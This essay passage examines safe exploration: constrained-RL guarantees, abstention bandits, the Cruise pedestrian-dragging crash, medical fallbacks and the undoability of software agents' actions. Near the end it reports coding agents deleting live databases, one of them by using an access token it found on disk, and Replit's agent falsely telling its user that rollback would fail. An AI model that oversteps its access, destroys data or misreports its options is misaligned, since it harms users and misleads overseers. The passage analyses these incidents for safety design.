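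So an agent can have "zero violation" and still crash. An agent that crashes in 1% of episodes meets a 1% limit, but its chance of getting through 1,000 episodes without a crash is about 0.004%. The designer can't set the limit to zero either. Costs are never negative, so no policy could then have an expected cost strictly below the limit, and *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) notes that its limit must be positive for this reason.

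Making the limit very small doesn't help either. To keep the total risk over $K$ episodes at 1%, the limit has to be $0.01/K$, and the gap can be no larger than that. The regret bound of Liu and colleagues grows as $\sqrt K$ divided by the gap, so it becomes at least $100K^{1.5}$, ignoring other factors. This exceeds the largest possible regret for any number of episodes.

Without a known safe policy, the guarantees are weaker. A second algorithm by Liu and colleagues bounds the total violation, but in that total an episode well below the limit can offset one above it. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) states that its guarantees on cumulative violation do not imply safety in each episode. According to *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), exploring an unknown constrained process without violations requires further assumptions. This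 is the Heaven or Hell problem again, and it is why SafeOpt has to start from settings known to be safe.

These theorems also assume that the system can be reset to its starting state. Researchers can reset a simulator or blocks on a laboratory table, but nobody can undo the harm when a robotaxi hits someone. A medical dosing system that makes one decision per patient satisfies the assumption, because each new patient is a fresh start regardless of what happened to the previous one. Every serious error is still permanent for the patient it harms, and only the cost limit protects patients from such errors.

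### Acting only near familiar ground

Liaw and Plaut use neither resets nor a cost limit. Their agent can always abstain and earn 0 instead of committing to an existing policy, whose losses have no limit. Each situation is a point in $n$-dimensional space, where the origin is the most familiar situation and distance from it measures unfamiliarity. Committing earns a positive reward at the origin, and that reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so the harm from committing at distance $R$ is less than $LR$.

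The first impossibility result concerns an agent that commits before looking at the distance. Suppose the chance that a situation lies farther than $R$ from the origin is $1/R$, so that one in ten lies beyond 10 and one in a thousand beyond 1,000. Each tenfold range of distances adds about 2.3 to the average distance, and there are infinitely many such ranges, so the average is infinite. If the reward for committing is 1 minus $L$ times the distance, an agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Real measurements have limits, so the average in a hospital would be finite. But standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every option, and the result shows why that is reckless when losses can be very large.

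The other impossibility result shows that caution can't stop regret from growing in proportion to the horizon. Suppose $L=1$, the agent faces 1,000 decisions, and every situation lies at distance 1,000. In one world, committing always earns 1. In the other, it always earns $-999$. An agent that never commits gives up 1,000 in the good world, and an agent that commits even once loses at least 999 in the bad one. Averaged over the two worlds, regret is at least about 500.

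Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the ball into small cubes and tries committing in each cube that comes up, keeping an average of the rewards there. Once the average is negative by more than noise and variation within the cube could explain, it abstains in that cube for good. Expected regret is then at most on the order of

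$$(L+s^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,\Pr(\text{outside the ball})$$

where $s^2$ measures the noise in the rewards. The theorem requires situations to arrive independently from one fixed distribution, and the agent has to know $L$, the noise and the horizon. The last term is the reward that the agent may give up by never acting on unfamiliar situations.

The bound becomes useful only once its main term falls below the number of decisions. If $L+s^2=1$ and constant factors are ignored, that takes about 24 million decisions when one number describes the situation, and about $10^{65}$ when four do, as for the insulin pump.

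Inside the ball, the agent acts until the evidence shows harm, so it is less cautious than the word "abstention" suggests. Over a million decisions with $L=1$, a single trial near the edge can cause a loss of about 14. The model allows fourteen later successes to make up for that loss, which doesn't hold when the loss is a patient's death. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every horizon. A longer horizon also enlarges the ball, so the agent tries more dangerous things. The theorem therefore limits the total loss but does not guarantee that the agent avoids every catastrophe.

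All of this assumes that abstaining earns 0 in every situation. For a physical machine, abstaining usually means stopping.

### Stopping on the road

In January 2024, Cruise filed a report on its worst accident with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). A law firm Cruise had hired, Quinn Emanuel, wrote the report, and the engineering firm Exponent contributed a technical analysis. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about six metres at up to 12 km/h.

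Exponent traced the second movement to the car's misclassification of the first impact. Just before the collision, the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from its laser sensors, which detected only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact. Its programmed response to a side impact was to stop in the outermost lane, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it drove on to find a better place to stop. It stopped when its left rear wheel was no longer turning at the same speed as the others. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

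The car was trying to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the definition requires only a stable stop, not the least possible risk. Remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, and suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars stranded in traffic may have encouraged a design that moved at once. He also says that without the wheel problem, the car might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet (30 metres).

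Staying put was the right fallback here. About eight minutes after the crash, emergency crews asked Cruise's remote staff to keep the car where it was. But during the San Francisco power cut, stationary Waymos held up an ambulance. Whether a car should stay or pull over depends on what is around and under it, and a car often needs its fallback because it has misjudged what is there.

Cruise had defined several fallbacks for system failures. A car with reduced abilities would pull over, one running on its backup system would slow down while steering out of junctions, and one that had lost its main driving system would stop in its lane. The ranking depends on how well the car can still drive. Before the impact that evening, the car could drive normally, but its estimate of the pedestrian's position was wrong.

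The assumption that one action is safe everywhere fails for robotaxis, because their fallback has to depend on the situation. Such a fallback is another policy and needs its own evidence of safety. The assumption is more plausible for a slow, wheeled warehouse robot, which can safely cut power to its wheels almost anywhere except in front of a fire exit. Cutting power to the motors is not a safe fallback for a drone in flight, because the drone would fall.

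### Withholding treatment

A dosing system that abstains is still making a treatment decision. Suppose a patient has a 5% risk of stroke per year without a blood thinner. A day without the drug adds a risk of about 0.014%, which may be acceptable while a doctor checks an odd laboratory value. If the system abstains for all 2,000 of its patients, each day without the drug causes 0.27 strokes on average, or about one every four days. During a stroke or a heavy bleed, even a few minutes without treatment can do permanent damage. The harm from abstaining depends on the patient and grows with time, but the abstention model always sets it to zero.

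A hospital can fix much of this by having the system hand the patient to the usual doctors and protocol when it abstains. The designer can then define the reward for committing as the improvement over usual care, so abstaining earns 0 by definition. Like the mentor guarantee, the resulting guarantee is relative, because some patients will die under usual care too. The reward also becomes harder to observe, because nobody knows how a patient who received the system's dose would have done under the protocol. The hospital has to estimate this from similar patients.

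Usual care can also serve as the known safe policy in a constrained process. Medicine has an advantage over robotics here because a hospital may have records of thousands of patients treated under its protocol, from which it can estimate $c^0$. The strict version of the assumption also requires the protocol's rate of harm to be below the limit by a known margin. If the hospital sets the limit at the protocol's own rate, the margin is zero and the agent cannot explore under the theorem. The hospital would have to declare a slightly higher rate acceptable during learning, which an ethics committee might well refuse.

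Standard care is most acceptable as a fallback when it is already running and can take the patient without delay. An automated insulin pump can return to the patient's previous fixed rate. Suspending insulin is the right response to falling glucose, but it becomes dangerous within hours for someone with type 1 diabetes. A prescription service can pass a renewal to a physician if the patient has enough tablets left. Some of the AI's refusals in Utah's pilot were overly cautious, so a physician has to follow up each refusal for the fallback to be safe.

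### Building undo into software

Software designers can build in resets that other domains lack. Version control keeps every saved version of a project, a snapshot stores a whole disk or database, and a staging copy lets an agent test a change before applying it to the live system. An agent can usually stop safely too, though not halfway through a change if that would leave a database inconsistent. Transactions prevent this by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do.

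Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, count an action as truly undoable only if the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever is acting can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. They apply a five-level scale to 536 tools that agents can call, such as functions that edit a file or issue a refund. In their draft ratings, 333 tools (62%) fall in the safest class, meant for read-only tools. Of the other 203, more than half (115) fall in the least reversible class. These ratings are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, only 75 matched the draft, and 67 were rated less reversible than in the draft.

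Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 sampled, looks far more reassuring. The two figures are compatible because the earlier one counts each tool once, while Anthropic's counts every use, and nearly half of those uses were in software engineering. However, Claude assigned the labels, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from tests. It also judged each action in isolation, which can hide the danger of combining them. For example, an agent's deletion of either a live database or its backup is recoverable, but deleting both is not.

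#### Restoring more than intended

Returning to an earlier state can do harm. Waghmare and Sufi compared ways of undoing edits that an agent's tool had made to test files, some of which a colleague had changed afterwards. Restoring a snapshot brought back the original file but erased the colleague's work. A merge that compared all three versions kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added. Under a theorem that requires only that the agent can return to its earlier state, restoring the snapshot and removing the table would both count as complete recoveries.

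*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that can automatically undo an agent's work, treating it like a database transaction. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step and runs these in reverse order if the task fails. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions, which an undo agent reverses if the attempt fails a check based on a measure of severity. Both are meant to provide the reset that the constrained theorems assume.

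Rolling back an agent's memory can also cause mistakes if the world isn't rolled back with it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which a designer can always restore to an earlier point, from the state of the world, which can be rolled back only in part. If an agent pays an invoice and its context is then restored to a point before the payment, it has no record of the payment and may pay again. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the context and the environment together and keeps notes on failed attempts so that the agent doesn't repeat them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined and finds that undoing effects outside the system is rarer still.

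### What came back after databases were deleted

An agent in Cursor took nine seconds to delete the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single request erased both the database and the backups stored with it, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Abdelwahab, writing on the blog of PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, explains that the agent had found an access token on disk and used it to call an old interface. Deletions through that interface were immediate and had no undo, although Railway's dashboard delayed them by 48 hours. Railway later recovered all the data. In a changelog of 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the interface now wait 48 hours too.

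In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of a course website while using Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reports that a setup mistake on a new laptop had left the automation unable to distinguish what was real from what was safe to delete. In his alexeyondata blog post *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev writes that support staff at Amazon's cloud service found a snapshot on their side and restored everything within about a day, including 1.9 million rows of course answers.

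In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database and told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin then recovered the data manually. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback systems and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The data came back in three of these well-known cases. In the fourth, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database in July 2026, and backups saved only part of it. Four cases that reached the news can't show how often recovery succeeds. Recovering a database also doesn't undo all the harm, since PocketOS's customers did not get back the 30 hours they lost.

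The successful recoveries also don't meet the conditions for a guarantee. Grigorev and PocketOS both depended on another company's staff, so neither case meets Waghmare and Sufi's requirement that whoever acts can restore the data without help. Grigorev did not know about the snapshot beforehand, and Replit's agent was wrong about its options. An agent can treat a deletion as recoverable only if someone has established beforehand that it is.

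Delayed deletion is an easy way to make a mistaken deletion recoverable. The data can be restored on request for 48 hours, so the assumption that the error is recoverable holds only if someone notices the loss within that time. People will notice a missing live database within minutes, but nobody may miss an archive for months.

### Effects that leave the system

Deleted data can be restored because this doesn't require cooperation from outsiders. But deleting the stored copy of a sent email or leaked data doesn't make the people who read it forget it. A leaked password can be replaced, unlike a leaked medical record. A bank may refund a payment, but fees and delays remain, and the recipient may already have spent the money. If an agent places an order or changes a setting on another company's system, that company may act on it before anyone notices the mistake. In these cases, the best available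 remedy is compensation.

Waghmare and Sufi's scale therefore never lets a backup lower the rating of a disclosure. They also test a guard that asks for approval when an agent that has read data tries to use a tool that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have asked for approval in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard asked 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. The guard caught the 11 additional attacks because it treats fetching a web page as a possible leak, since the address an agent requests can contain data. But asking for approval means relying on a mentor again, and people can click through prompts without checking them.

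A company can avoid some of these requests by delaying whatever leaves its systems, as it already does with deletions. If outgoing emails and payments wait in a queue for an hour, cancelling one in that time fully undoes it, because no outsider has seen it yet. An agent that works on a snapshotted copy, and whose outgoing effects are all held this way, comes close to satisfying the assumption that all errors are recoverable. It can then learn by trial and error without a mentor until someone releases the queue.
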